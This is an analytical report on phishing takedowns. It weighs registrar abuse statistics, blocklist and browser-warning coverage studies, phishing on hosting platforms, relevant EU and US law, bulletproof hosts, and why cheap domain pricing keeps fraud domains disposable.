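Namecheap and Spaceship confirmed phishing in 116,871, or 27%, of their 2025 tickets, according to figures that Levy (2026) forwarded to the policy group. By contrast, Luke Wood, who manages Netcraft's relations with infrastructure companies, wrote that Netcraft had submitted 261,995 confirmed phishing domains to registrars and registries during the year, and that only 0.34%, about 900, were still outstanding.

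| Company | What it counted in 2025 | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucows, one registrar | Web-form tickets marked as phishing | 98,212 | 8% concerned phishing |
| Namecheap and Spaceship | Tickets reporting phishing | 432,796 | 27% confirmed |
| Netcraft | Domains it had confirmed before reporting | 261,995 | All but 0.34% "actioned" |

The percentages aren't comparable. Tucows sorted tickets by subject and didn't check whether the phishing reports were correct, so its share of confirmed cases would be 8% at most. Namecheap counted tickets, some of which cover several domains. Netcraft removed the invalid reports before counting.

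Registrars see the unconfirmed 73% as a problem with the reports. Namecheap offered the figures as evidence that many complaints are not actionable, and the misplaced sales enquiries at Tucows support that view. So do the complaints ICANN receives, which rose by about 52% between January 2025 and January 2026 and were mostly unactionable. One group sent hundreds of reports to registrars and complained to ICANN the same day that the registrars had not acted.

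People who report phishing have reason to doubt that explanation. As the lawyer Marc Trachtenberg pointed out in the exchange with Ching, Namecheap didn't say why it had failed to confirm the reports. Some of the pages may have been hidden from its abuse desk, like those behind the parcel and toll messages. ICANN's compliance staff said that such tricks, which include blocking visitors from other countries, made it harder to tell whether a registrar couldn't reproduce the evidence, whether the abuse had already ended, or whether the registrar should have acted. Trustname shows that a registrar can use "lack of evidence" as an excuse, although nothing suggests that Namecheap does.

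Netcraft's figures suggest that well-documented reports nearly always succeed eventually. But Wood didn't say how long that took or what counted as "actioned". Another member of the group asked whether the total included hacked domains, and nobody in the thread answered. Since many phishing pages disappear without a registrar's help, a reporter who waits long enough will have few open cases whatever the registrars do.

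Both explanations are probably right for some tickets, and slow handling can turn a good report into a bad one. If a desk opens a report the morning after it arrives, the page is more likely than not to be gone already, going by Lee and colleagues' median. The employee sees an error and marks the ticket as unconfirmed, so the fraudster keeps the domain and the registrar counts another poor report.

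To find out how often this happens, a registrar could have a program visit each reported link as soon as the report arrives, using a phone's settings and a connection in the country the fraudster is targeting. The registrar could then compare the pages that loaded with the desk's later decisions. None of the companies in this discussion published such a comparison, so the 73% can't be used to measure either false reports or registrars' failures.

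### Who has a reason to push

A registrar gains little from handling reports well. The victims usually aren't its customers, each investigation takes staff time, and a mistaken suspension can anger a customer. Whether a site is taken down therefore depends a lot on how hard the person requesting it is willing to push.

In *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (2008), Moore and Clayton compared how quickly different kinds of online material were removed. They concluded that the requester's incentives mattered more than the legal penalties or criminals' methods of resisting removal. Banks pursued phishing sites that used their names, and those sites went offline fairly quickly. Sites that recruited money mules, people who pass stolen money through their own accounts, lasted much longer. These sites hurt banks in general, so no single bank had much reason to pay for their removal.

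Even when a bank paid a company to remove phishing sites, some could stay up because the company didn't know about them. *The Consequence of Non-cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, Moore and Clayton's other paper that year, covered six months of phishing reports from several sources, including two such companies. Each company was unaware of large numbers of sites that others had already found. CircleID's *$300 Million Annual Loss Due to Non-Cooperation in Fight Against Phishing* reported that sites lasted about five days longer when the responsible company never learned of them, and two days longer when it learned of them late.

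The takedown companies kept their lists private because they competed with one another. Moore and Clayton noted that antivirus companies also compete but share samples of malicious software, and recommended that takedown companies share their phishing addresses in the same way.

Sharing has become easier since then. The DNS Research Federation combined phishing reports from four feeds for its measurements, and a registrar could use such feeds to check its own domains without waiting for a complaint. ICANN encourages such checks but doesn't require them. Registrars also have a reason to avoid them, because a registrar that finds good evidence of abuse must then act on it.

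ICANN is trying to weaken that incentive by using abuse data to choose some of the companies it reviews, instead of waiting for complaints. Under its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026), presented in April, staff rank registrars and registries by measures such as how much reported abuse they have and how promptly they deal with it. A registrar that ignores its reports can still rank near the top. ICANN plans to review five to seven companies each quarter and check whether reported domains go offline sooner over the following six months.

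## What blocklists and browser warnings catch

Browsers can warn people about a fraud site even when a registrar is slow to act. How many people these warnings protect depends on which sites the blocklist operators find and how soon the warnings reach users.

### From a report to a warning

A blocklist operator first has to find the fraud site. A customer of the impersonated company may report it, or the operator may spot the link in spam or come across the page while scanning new websites. Browsers also help, and *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) describes how Chrome does so, based on its source code. Chrome scores each page on the user's device and shows a warning if the score is high enough. It also sends the address to Google, whose servers run a separate check and may add the site to the Safe Browsing list that other people's browsers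 use.

Finding a fraud site seems to be the slowest step in blocking it. In the victim study by Oest and colleagues, people were visiting the sites hours before any feed listed them.

Blocklist operators then check the reported site, because a wrong entry can cut an honest business off from its customers. PhishTank publishes a report immediately but labels the site as phishing only after its volunteers confirm it. OpenPhish, another public list, checks each site before publishing it, according to *PhishLang* (2024), a paper on phishing detection. A browser or mail filter designed to keep false alarms low will use only confirmed entries, so it has to wait for the check under either approach.

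The entry then has to reach users' software. For years Chrome checked sites against a copy of the list on the user's device, which it refreshed every 30 to 60 minutes. Google (2024) announced that Chrome would check addresses in real time instead, because most unsafe sites now lasted less than ten minutes. Lee and colleagues measured a much longer median for phishing pages, 5.5 hours, but Google's figure covers unsafe sites of every kind.

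Mail filters and networks use blocklists too. A mail filter can hold back a message that contains a listed link, but only if the link was listed before the message arrived. A DNS resolver, the service that looks up a domain's numerical address for a user's device, can block the lookup when the domain is on a list. A browser can check a page's full address, but a resolver receives only the domain name, so blocking a hacked business's domain this way also blocks its legitimate pages, just as suspending the domain would.

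### Three measures of coverage

People who say that a blocklist works well may mean that it eventually includes most fraud sites, that it adds them quickly, or that it blocks most visits to them. A list can eventually include most fraud sites and still fail to block most visits to them.

Suppose fraudsters put up 100 sites and each attracts 100 visitors, with 30 arriving in the first hour, 50 over the next five hours and 20 after that. One blocklist includes 90 of the sites but takes six hours to add each one. By then 80 of each site's visitors have arrived, so the list can protect at most 90 × 20 = 1,800 of the 10,000 people, or 18%. Another list includes only 60 of the sites but adds each one after an hour, so it can protect at most 60 × 70 = 4,200 people, or 42%. Comparing the lists only by the share of sites they include would favor the one that can protect fewer people.

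Real visits are also spread unevenly across attacks. A blocklist that missed only the largest 10% of attacks in the victim study would have included the other 90% but protected at most 11% of the visitors the company could identify.

An early test, *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists*, followed 191 phishing sites that were less than half an hour old. Most of the blocklists included fewer than 20% of the sites at the start and between 47% and 83% twelve hours later. But 63% of the phishing campaigns had ended within two hours, so many of the later listings came too late to protect anyone.

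The share of visits blocked matters most to victims and is the hardest to measure. Browser companies can count the warnings they show, but not the visits to fraud sites they never identified. Pourmohamad and colleagues cite an estimate that 75% of victims reach a phishing page before a blocklist blocks it.

### Tests with planted pages

Researchers rarely know when a real phishing site went up or who has reported it. They can control both by setting up harmless copies of phishing sites. PayPal allowed two such experiments to imitate its pages.

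In *PhishFarm*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues put 2,380 test sites online and reported groups of them to ten anti-phishing organisations. The full-scale test ran in mid-2018. Some fraud sites hide from automated checkers, and test sites that did the same were on average over 55% less likely to be blocklisted. The researchers also found that warnings weren't working properly in the mobile versions of Chrome, Safari and Firefox. After they told the companies, protection on phones became more consistent.

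The second experiment, *PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2020), ran from May to December 2019 and used 2,862 test pages. In each of six rounds, 54 pages did nothing to evade detection, and the researchers reported these to the blocklists straight away. On desktop browsers, Google Safe Browsing listed 92.9% of them, typically in just under an hour. Microsoft's SmartScreen, the filter in Edge, listed 93.2%, typically in 2 hours 48 minutes. Opera's filter was as fast as Google's but listed only 60.5%.

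On phones, Chrome and Safari warned about 57.8% of the plain pages, even though they also rely on Google. Google may have closed that gap since 2019. If the gap remains, it would leave people especially exposed to fake courier texts, which they usually open on their phones.

Google's average would have been close to 100% without one bad round. In September 2019, its coverage of the plain pages fell to 65% and Microsoft's to 61%. The researchers found that PayPal's own detection system had apparently stopped visiting most of the pages that people reported to PayPal. This failure at an impersonated company had probably weakened both lists. Coverage recovered in the next round, and PayPal later confirmed and fixed the fault.

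Results also depended on who received the report. When the researchers reported pages only to the industry body APWG, 98% still reached Google's list, typically in under three hours, compared with 16% when they reported only to PayPal. Evidence also helped. In a test of reporting methods, Google listed 91% of pages reported through a Chrome extension that lets people attach evidence, compared with 20% after ordinary reports containing only an address. But pages reported through the extension typically took ten hours to be listed, longer than most phishing pages last.

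Results were weaker in a later test, in April 2023, when Pourmohamad and colleagues planted undisguised pages and Google listed 10% of them within an hour and 51% within seven days. They were studying how detections inside Chrome feed the shared list, so the figures don't show that Google had become worse at handling direct reports.

The 2019 figures for plain pages are close to a best case, because the researchers reported every page immediately and kept it online for a week. APWG's *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring* proposes running tests like these continuously, which could show whether blocklists slow down as fraud sites multiply. Occasional experiments by different teams can't show this.

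### How the lists do against real fraud sites

Google's coverage is much lower for phishing pages in the wild. Lee and colleagues found that Google listed 18.4% of the 286,237 addresses in their study. The median delay before listing was 5.8 hours, and the mean was 108.7 hours, or about four and a half days.

A warning would have helped hardly anyone on some of the missing 82%, since even a page that disappears after twenty minutes counts as a miss. The pages Google listed had a median lifetime of 7.9 hours, compared with 2.7 hours for the rest. Lee and colleagues think this is because Google prioritises sites that do more harm. A simpler explanation is that Google has more time to find pages that stay up longer.

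The paper's most alarming figure is 83.93%, which it describes both as the share of Google's listings that came after the phishing page was down and as the share of phishing sites that were gone by Google's average detection time of 108.7 hours (about four and a half days). The second description fits the rest of the data better, because about 16% of the listed sites lasted longer than four and a half days. If it is right, the figure is a poor guide to the typical case, because a few very late listings pull the average up, while half of the listings came within 5.8 hours.

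Results also depend heavily on which sites researchers choose. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) found that Google listed 74.2% of phishing sites that had their own hosting, with a median delay of 51 minutes. The 18% that Lee and colleagues found three years later isn't directly comparable, because they used a different feed and included pages on free hosting platforms, which Google missed far more often in the 2022 study too. They also worked from a downloaded copy of Google's list, which may not reflect the real-time checks that Chrome now makes.

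The most recent test covers other kinds of fraud as well as phishing. Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026), in *ReDence*, ran an AI investigator on websites with newly issued security certificates from 1 to 28 October 2026. It examined 552,809 working sites, and the researchers confirmed 4,042 of them as scams. They then checked whether each site was flagged by any of four widely used products: Google Safe Browsing, SmartScreen, and the Malwarebytes and Norton browser extensions.

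| Product | All scam sites, first check | All scam sites, after seven days | Credential phishing, first check | Other scams, first check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 16.3% | 33.0% | 44.1% | 7.9% |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 15.2% | 31.3% | 41.6% | 7.3% |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 16.0% | 38.4% | 36.8% | 9.7% |
| Norton Safe Web | 20.1% | 46.1% | 49.9% | 11.2% |
| At least one of the four | 27.5% | not given | 61.2% | 17.4% |

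The study itself probably raised the seven-day figures, because Kaur and colleagues reported every site to all four companies and to the hosting providers as soon as they found it. For 412 sites, at least one of the companies confirmed that the report had helped it identify the threat. The first check may understate how well the products work, because some of the sites were so new that they may not have had visitors yet.

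Neither problem explains why Google's delay was shorter for credential phishing, which tries to steal login details, than for other scams. The median was about 30 hours for sites that imitated banks or card companies, four days for fake shops and almost six days for home-improvement scams. A single page is enough to identify a fake bank login, but exposing a fake investment firm may require clicking through several pages and checking whether the company exists. Banks also have a reason to report sites that use their names, while an invented shop may not imitate any business that would complain.

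Site removals followed the same pattern. At the first check, 34.8% of the credential phishing sites were already offline, compared with 12.6% of the others. People who come across a fake shop are therefore less likely to get a warning and more likely to find the site still working.

### Protective DNS

Protective DNS uses a resolver that refuses to look up listed domains. It covers every device on a network, including those without security software. In the United States, a non-profit offers it free to state and local government agencies.

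*Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (Plonka, Palacio and Perouli, 2025) tested how protective DNS might work on a network that serves hundreds of research and education institutions. It compared three free blocklists with a week of the network's DNS traffic from June 2025. The 890 million response packets contained 1.79 million different names. The lists matched 2,907, 236 and 27 of these names. Together they would have blocked 3,140 names, or fewer than one in 500.

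This shows that a network's protection could depend heavily on which list it picks. It's unclear whether the lists performed badly, because nobody knows how many of the 1.79 million names were harmful. Plonka and colleagues also found that one list blocked a frequently visited domain that another list's curator deliberately kept available. The lists rarely explain why a domain is on them, so a network manager who gets a complaint about a blocked site has little information for judging whether the block is justified.

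### Estimating what every list misses

Combining blocklists helps because they overlap little. Interisle's *Research Methodology* explains that each of its sources lists domains that none of the others do. Interisle counted 299,369 phishing domains for November 2025, a total it describes as a minimum. The NetBeacon Institute, which uses fewer sources, counted 28,076 for the same month, so its high mitigation rates may not hold for the many domains it didn't count.

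The overlap between two lists also gives an estimate of how many sites are on neither. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If list B includes 30% of the sites on list A, it presumably includes about 30% of all sites. The estimated total is the size of A times the size of B, divided by the number of sites on both.

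Suppose there are 1,000 fraud sites. List A includes 400 of them, list B includes 300, and 120 are on both. The formula gives 400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000, which is correct. Together, the lists include 580 different sites, so they miss 420.

Suppose B's operator adds 180 entries copied from A. B grows to 480 sites and the overlap to 300, so the estimated total falls to 400 × 480 / 300 = 640. Together the lists still include the same 580 sites and miss 420, but the estimate implies that they miss only 60. If B copied everything on A, the estimate would be 580, and the lists would appear to miss nothing.

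Blocklists can overlap without copying each other directly. Lee and colleagues say that blocklists do not share their addresses and that Google has no access to APWG's data. Yet in the 2019 experiment, almost every page that the researchers reported only to APWG ended up on Google's list, and a fault at PayPal coincided with a drop in both Google's and Microsoft's coverage. Information was clearly passing between these organisations somehow, so their overlap can't be treated as coincidence.

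Lists that specialise cause the opposite error. If one covers fake banks and another covers malware, they will have few sites in common however thorough they are, and the estimate will be too high. In the protective DNS data, the two larger sets of matches had 27 names in common, which gives an estimate of about 25,000 harmful names. The largest and smallest sets had three in common, which gives about 26,000. The close agreement between these estimates can be misleading, because the second is based on only three shared names and the three lists' curators don't agree on what counts as a threat.

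A better approach is to search for fraud sites without using the lists, then check how many of those sites are listed. When Kaur and colleagues did this, at least 71% of the scam sites they found were missing from all four products at the first check. The true share could be higher, since scams that one system recognises easily are probably easy for the others to recognise too.

*PhishLumos* (2025) gives a more encouraging figure. It describes a system that starts from one phishing address and looks for the rest of the campaign. At least one of the 90 security engines on VirusTotal later flagged 80.5% of the 77,391 new addresses the system found. But a flag from one engine protects only the people whose software uses it. The remaining fifth may include harmless sites, because the researchers checked for false alarms only among popular websites.

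## Fraud pages on shared hosting platforms

A registrar can't remove a single page from a hosting platform without cutting off the platform's other customers, but the company being imitated may complain to the registrar anyway. Mohamed Hamed, who runs the anti-phishing firm PhishEye, gives a made-up example in CircleID's *Phishing Has Moved Below the Registrable Domain, but Abuse Policy Has Not*. A bank's customers get a text with a link to secure-login-update.pages.dev, and the bank complains to the domain's registrar, as it would about any phishing site. But pages.dev belongs to Cloudflare, and only Cloudflare can remove the fake login page.

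### How much phishing is on platforms

Interisle counted 202,585 phishing attacks that used subdomain providers in the year to April 2025 and 432,990 in the year after, according to the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity*. Phishing attacks of all kinds also more than doubled, from 1.96 million to 4.25 million, so subdomain providers' share stayed at about 10%.

That share used to be much higher. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2024* (2024) found more than 450,000 subdomains used for phishing, or 24% of all attacks. Strutt and Piscitello attribute the subsequent drop largely to less phishing on Google's Blogspot, and the latest rise to other providers. So the recent doubling only brought platform phishing back to near its earlier peak, while phishing on other domains grew far beyond it.

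*Nearly 40,000 phishing attacks hit US financial firms in H1 2026* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Netcraft found that one in eight phishing addresses used free hosting. Hamed counted 29,300 "indicators" (web addresses, domains and IP addresses) that first appeared between 15 July and 20 October 2026. Of these, 9,169, or 31%, were on hosting platforms, about two and a half times Netcraft's share.

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Share on platforms |
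|---|---|---|---|
| Interisle | Phishing attacks | Year to April 2024 | 24% |
| Interisle | Phishing attacks | Year to April 2025 | 10% |
| Interisle | Phishing attacks | Year to April 2026 | 10% |
| PhishEye | Web addresses, domains and IP addresses | July to October 2026 | 31% |
| Netcraft | Phishing addresses | First half of 2026 | About 13% |

Much of the gap between Interisle's and PhishEye's figures for the platforms' share of phishing probably comes from how much other phishing each collected. PhishEye gathered about 300 indicators a day from public feeds and its own searches. Interisle recorded nearly 16,000 attacks a day between May and July 2026, based on the Cybercrime Information Center's quarterly total. Interisle finds far more platform phishing, about 1,200 attacks a day over the last full year compared with PhishEye's 94. But it also finds a very large number of domains that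 fraudsters bought themselves, which lowers the platforms' share.

The definitions differ too. PhishEye included Google Docs and public storage folders, which a count of subdomain providers may leave out. Interisle also merges related web addresses into a single attack. Interisle's broader collection makes 10% the better guide to phishing as a whole, though neither share measures how many victims the pages reach.

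Phishing on shared hosting platforms is unusually concentrated in a few companies. In Hamed's data, Google's services hosted 39% of it, Cloudflare's 26% and Vercel's 11%. With GitHub Pages included, the four companies accounted for 83%. Interisle, by contrast, found phishing domains at 3,729 registrars in the year to April 2026. Improvements at four companies could therefore reach most of the fraud pages on platforms, whereas ICANN has to influence thousands of registrars.

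### Finding and removing the pages

These pages are harder for outsiders to find than fraud sites with their own domains. A new domain usually gets its own security certificate, which appears in public logs that defenders watch, but a page on a free platform often doesn't need a separate certificate. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* examined 17 website builders and found that every site on them used the builder's certificate. *Phishing in the Noise* (Nowak, Mazurczyk and Syta, 2026) reports that shared certificates are still common on free platforms. The AI investigator that Kaur and colleagues built started from newly issued certificates, so it would have missed many of these pages.

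Other warning signs are missing too. Phishing pages on website builders had a median domain age of 13.7 years, because the domains belonged to the builders, compared with 71 days for phishing sites with their own hosting. Google had indexed only 4.1% of the pages on builders. *PhiShark2026* (2026), a dataset for phishing research, excludes server and registration records from its comparisons of free-hosted pages because those records often describe the provider. Investigators therefore have to rely mainly on the page itself.

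The platform has better information because it can see who opened the account, what else that customer has published and the files behind each page, and it can check all of this before the page goes live. But legitimate and fraudulent pages built from the same templates look much alike. On the website builder Weebly, their code had a median similarity of 79%. Many other platforms are for software developers, and Strutt and Piscitello say these platforms have trouble spotting disguised scripts quickly.

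Reporting a fraud page gets very different results depending on the platform. In the study of website builders, researchers detected more than 31,400 phishing pages between November 2022 and March 2023 and reported them to the companies hosting them. Some companies removed the pages, but several were slow to do so or never did. Hamed argues for standard reporting by hosting providers, which would let a bank compare them without timing the removals itself.

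Fraudsters can also make a live page look as if the host has already removed it. *Bank Phishing Sites Show Fake 'Suspended' Pages to Evade Takedowns* (Arghire, 2026) describes more than 200 sites that showed first-time visitors a fake bank page and returning visitors a notice that the account was suspended. An employee who visits the page twice while checking a complaint could easily close the complaint by mistake. Researchers who time removals by revisiting a page could also mistake the notice for a removal and record too short a lifetime.

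### Opening another account

Removing a page from a platform does more damage to a campaign than removing one from a rented server. If the server is shut down, a fraudster who owns parcel-redelivery.example can connect it to a new one, and the links in messages already sent will work again. Losing a pages.dev account also means losing the address, so those links stay broken unless they go through another address the fraudster controls.

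The study of website builders found that a fraudster could publish a new page in minutes and switch to another free service after being blocked. If a replacement takes ten minutes and the platform removes each page after five and a half hours, the fraudster has a working page 97% of the time. Cutting the removal time to one hour only lowers this to 86%. Faster removal protects people who haven't yet opened the old link, but it doesn't stop the fraudster from sending new ones. To stop new links, the platform has to recognise the same customer when they come back.

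SecuriTricks' *GitBait* (2026) describes a campaign that used GitHub Pages over three years to target at least 12 Mexican financial institutions. It involved more than 100 associated domains, each with several phishing pages.

Fraudsters also move between platforms. The Cybercrime Information Center found that phishing attacks on Weebly's network roughly quadrupled to 129,363 in the year to April 2026, then fell to 16,114 in the next three months, about half the previous quarterly average. These counts can't show whether Weebly tightened its checks or fraudsters moved to platforms they preferred. When phishing on Blogspot fell, fraudsters could also buy cheap domains, and Interisle recorded 36% more malicious registrations in the same study.

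The InterPlanetary File System (IPFS) is a harder case because it has no single host. Many computers can store copies of the same file, and most people open it through a website called a gateway. The gateway's operator can block a fraudulent file, but the file may still be available through another gateway. Attacks on the network of Protocol Labs, the company that created IPFS, rose from 4,703 to 71,530 in a year.

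### Sites behind a proxy

Cloudflare appears in phishing complaints more often than any other host, partly because it runs two different services. It hosts the pages on pages.dev, and its content delivery network acts as a proxy for pages stored elsewhere. Anyone who looks up a site behind the proxy sees a Cloudflare address.

Interisle assigns each attack to the network that owns the address, so its figures for Cloudflare combine the two services. It counted 1,385,812 attacks on Cloudflare's network in the year to April 2026, about a third of all phishing. There were only 432,990 subdomain attacks across all providers that year. Even if all of them were on Cloudflare, at least two-thirds of the phishing on its network was probably on customers' own domains, behind the proxy.

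Registrars can still suspend those domains as they would any other fraud site's, because the proxy hides the server but not the domain's registration. Cloudflare's large share therefore doesn't mean that a third of phishing is out of registrars' reach.

Cloudflare can't delete pages it only relays, as it has long argued. It forwards complaints to the hosting company and can put a warning in front of a phishing page. Forwarding a complaint takes time and achieves little if the hosting company ignores it. Cloudflare could also stop relaying the site, which would force the fraudster to expose the server or find another proxy.

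APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) gives Cloudflare a similar share for April to June, 34% of phishing sites. RouterHosting, which rents out virtual servers, came second with 12%, followed by Amazon with 11%, Node Host with 9% and Microsoft with 7%. But these shares come from a chart that appears among the security firm Fortra's figures on fraudulent business emails, and they may not describe phishing in general. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity in Hosting Networks (ASNs)*, which covers May to July, puts Cloudflare's share at 26% but lists only 1,219 attacks, less than 0.1% of the total, on the network under RouterHosting's name. RouterHosting may also use other networks, but they would have to account for a very large gap.

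### What the law requires of hosts

The European Union's Digital Services Act binds hosting companies, which ICANN's contracts don't. It has applied in full since February 2024 and covers companies based elsewhere if they offer services in the EU. Article 16 requires every host to let people report illegal content electronically. A useful report explains why the content is illegal and gives its exact address. The host must make a timely and careful decision and share it with the person who reported the content.

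The act also gives hosts a reason to remove illegal content they know about. Under Article 6, a host isn't liable for a customer's illegal content it doesn't know about, but it can lose that protection if it finds out and doesn't act "expeditiously". A report counts as knowledge if a diligent host could see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. A fake bank login page should easily meet that standard, but a fake shop may not.

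The Digital Services Act doesn't set a number of hours for "expeditiously", just as ICANN doesn't for "promptly". Article 8 also rules out any general duty to monitor what customers publish, so a platform can comply by waiting for reports. That limits how many people the act can protect, since most of the victims whom Oest and colleagues traced had visited the site before any feed listed it. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) went further and recommended that free hosting services use advanced tools to prevent abuse, but the recommendation isn't binding.

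Cloudflare's hosting and proxy services also fall under different rules. The duty to handle reports applies to pages.dev because Cloudflare stores those pages. The act's preamble classes a service that is purely a proxy as "caching", which carries no such duty. A caching service has to remove its stored copy once it learns that the original has gone or that a court or authority has ordered its removal. A bank's complaint about a phishing page that is still live does not oblige the service to remove its copy.

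In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects hosts from civil lawsuits over what their customers publish. A bank can sometimes use copyright law instead, because a fake page usually copies the bank's text and pictures. A host that ignores a valid copyright notice risks losing its legal protection from infringement claims.

### Hosts that ignore complaints

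These rules work best on companies that want to operate openly. The security firm Silent Push defines a "bulletproof" host as one that ignores, resists or fails to answer legitimate abuse reports.

Omegatech, a new host of this kind registered in the Seychelles, appears in Netcraft's figures for the first half of 2026. Within six months, it had 3% of the phishing aimed at American financial firms, Udinmwen reported. If that is a share of the nearly 40,000 phishing addresses Netcraft counted, it comes to about 1,200. Interisle's Cybercrime Information Center, which covers more targets, recorded 8,295 phishing attacks hosted at Omegatech's 5,120 addresses between February and April, which ranked it 13th among all hosting networks. Omegatech was missing from the next quarter's top 20, but the company in 20th place had 8,972 attacks, so Omegatech could have dropped off the list without becoming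 any less active.

*OmegaTech*, a profile by ConnectWise, which makes software for IT providers, traced where the addresses came from. The network was registered in January 2026, but other networks had previously used all 20 of its address blocks. Twelve of the blocks had passed through a network registered in a German company's name without its involvement. ConnectWise warns that this history doesn't prove common ownership, and that concentrated abuse doesn't prove a host knowingly supports it. But because addresses can move between networks, blocking a host by its company name may not work for long.

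ConnectWise considers it reasonable for organisations with no business need for Omegatech to block its whole network, using an up-to-date list of its addresses. In a sample of security incidents, most of which involved malware, 24 Omegatech addresses appeared in 14%. Blocking the network would also stop pages that nobody has reported yet, but it could cut off legitimate customers. A registrar can still suspend any domain that a fraudster uses there, even if the host does not cooperate.

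Governments can act against the host itself, but this takes far longer than removing a page. The United States imposed sanctions on the Russian bulletproof host Media Land in November 2025, with support from Britain and Australia. The related US indictment followed a seven-year FBI investigation, according to the email industry site emailexpert.

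## Why fraud domains are cheap and disposable

When a registrar suspends a scam domain such as parcel-redelivery.example, the fraudster loses the victims the site would still have reached, but can buy another name for a dollar or two. These replacements stay cheap because of how companies price domain names.

### Why the first year costs so little

A registry charges registrars a wholesale price for each name, and each registrar sets its own retail price. A registry that wants to grow can cut the wholesale price of new names or pay a rebate to registrars that reach a sales target. Registrars often pass some of the saving on to customers. These offers usually cover only the first year, and the name then renews at a higher price. The companies hope some buyers will build something on the name and keep paying for it.

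In *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market*, Interisle (2026) found newer domain endings on sale for less than $2 and some names for as little as $0.49. The Japanese registrar GMO offered .BOND names for ¥114, about $0.75, and registered more than a million of them in the last two months of 2025. Verisign, the .com registry, also ran a discount programme in 2025, and some registrars sold .com names for less than half the $10.26 it normally charges them. Registrars may also sell names below cost to attract customers who will then pay for web hosting or email.

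Suppose a name costs $1 for the first year and $15 for each year after that. Over five years, a bakery that keeps its name pays $61, while a fraudster who buys a new name every year and abandons the old one pays $5. Raising the renewal price would increase the bakery's bill but not the fraudster's.

A registrar that sells first-year registrations at a loss needs enough customers to renew. If it loses $2 on each first-year sale and earns $5 on each renewal, 40% of buyers must renew once for it to break even. Across all gTLDs, 67% of names due for renewal in 2025 were renewed. The rate was 0.5% for .BOND and 0.9% for .SBS, too low for renewals to cover the discounts on those endings.

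Very low renewal rates, which Interisle treats as a sign of large-scale abuse, are weak evidence on their own because speculators and people who lose interest in a project also let cheap names lapse. Registrants renewed only 18.7% of .XYZ names in 2025, but blocklists have listed 3.8% of the .XYZ names created that year.

### How many domains fraudsters buy

Registrars sold 84,961,989 new gTLD domains in 2025. By 18 May 2026, blocklists had added 8,496,811 of them, or 10%. Interisle projects that criminals bought about 16.8 million in total, or 20%.

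Some buyers leave a name idle for months because security filters treat new names as suspicious, so blocklists will keep adding domains registered in 2025 through the rest of 2026. Interisle projects that these late additions will bring the total to 10.1 million. It then adds two unlisted domains for every three listed ones, a ratio from a study in which ICANN's researchers looked for names bought in the same batches as blocklisted names. This raises the projection to 16.8 million (10.1 million × 5/3).

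| Part of the total | Domains | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklisted by 18 May 2026 | 8.5 million | Count |
| Blocklisted later in 2026 | 1.6 million | Assumption, based on the previous year |
| Bought by the same people but never blocklisted | 6.7 million | Assumption, based on ICANN's ratio |

Half of the headline figure is assumed rather than counted. The 1.6 million looks conservative, since blocklists added 2.32 million of the previous year's domains between June and December 2025.

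The 6.7 million figure is less certain. When Interisle looked for unlisted neighbours in individual domain endings, it found 38% to 63% more domains, below the 67% in the projection. Blocklists may also later add some of those neighbours, in which case the projection counts them twice. Using the lowest ratio and leaving out later listings gives 8.5 million × 1.38, or 11.7 million, which is 14% of the year's new domains. The true share could also be higher than 20%, because ICANN's researchers left out batches of more than 1,000 names.

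The domain industry objected more to the count than to the projection. Christian Dawson directs the i2Coalition, a trade association for domain and internet infrastructure companies. In CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse*, he pointed out that Interisle counts both domains that blocklists don't assign to any type of abuse and scams that fall outside ICANN's rules. He also argued that a blocklist listing alone isn't enough evidence to suspend a domain, and that the study doesn't measure what registrars had already done about listed domains.

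In *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse*, Aaron replied for Interisle that the study never called for automatic suspension, and that investment scams do immense harm whether or not ICANN's definition covers them. The broader count is better for estimating how many domains fraudsters use, but it would be the wrong measure for judging whether a registrar had broken its contract.

Dawson's concern that the count includes hosting platforms matters less, because the count covers only domains registered in 2025 and most established platforms are much older.

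Interisle's claim that fraudsters themselves bought about 98% of the listed domains deserves more caution. The firm counts a domain as malicious if a blocklist adds it within 90 days of registration, so a new online shop listed by mistake would count as a criminal's. Interisle chose blocklists with a reputation for few false alarms, but the 98% figure can't be used to check their accuracy. The 8.5 million is best read as the number of new domains that security companies thought worth blocking.

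Two of those companies, Spamhaus and SURBL, supply most of the listings. They also sponsored the study, along with APWG, Meta, the data company DomainTools and the Coalition for Online Accountability. Interisle says its sponsors had no influence on the findings. The i2Coalition's members also have a stake in the argument.

### Where they buy them

Five registrars sold half of the blocklisted domains.

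| Registrar | New domains in 2025 | Blocklisted and judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynadot | 4.90 million | 1,029,018 | 21.0% |
| Gname | 2.48 million | 997,771 | 40.2% |
| Namecheap | 10.20 million | 816,805 | 8.0% |
| NameSilo | 3.03 million | 621,268 | 20.5% |
| GoDaddy | 12.37 million | 586,799 | 4.7% |
| NiceNIC (12th) | 0.18 million | 157,970 | 87.6% |

The registrars with the highest percentages of malicious domains don't sell the most of them. At eight registrars, more than half of the new names ended up on blocklists, but together these registrars sold only about 1.1 million of the blocklisted names, or 14% of the total. If ICANN had terminated all eight and none of their customers had gone elsewhere, the other 86% would have remained. GoDaddy had one of the lowest percentages of blocklisted names but sold almost four times as many of them as NiceNIC.

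A registrar can suspend many domains and still sell mostly to fraudsters. NiceNIC (2026) reported receiving complaints about 10,314 domains in April and pausing 8,160 of them, with an average response time of two days. It sold about 15,000 new domains in an average month of 2025, so the number it paused in April was more than half of its average monthly sales.

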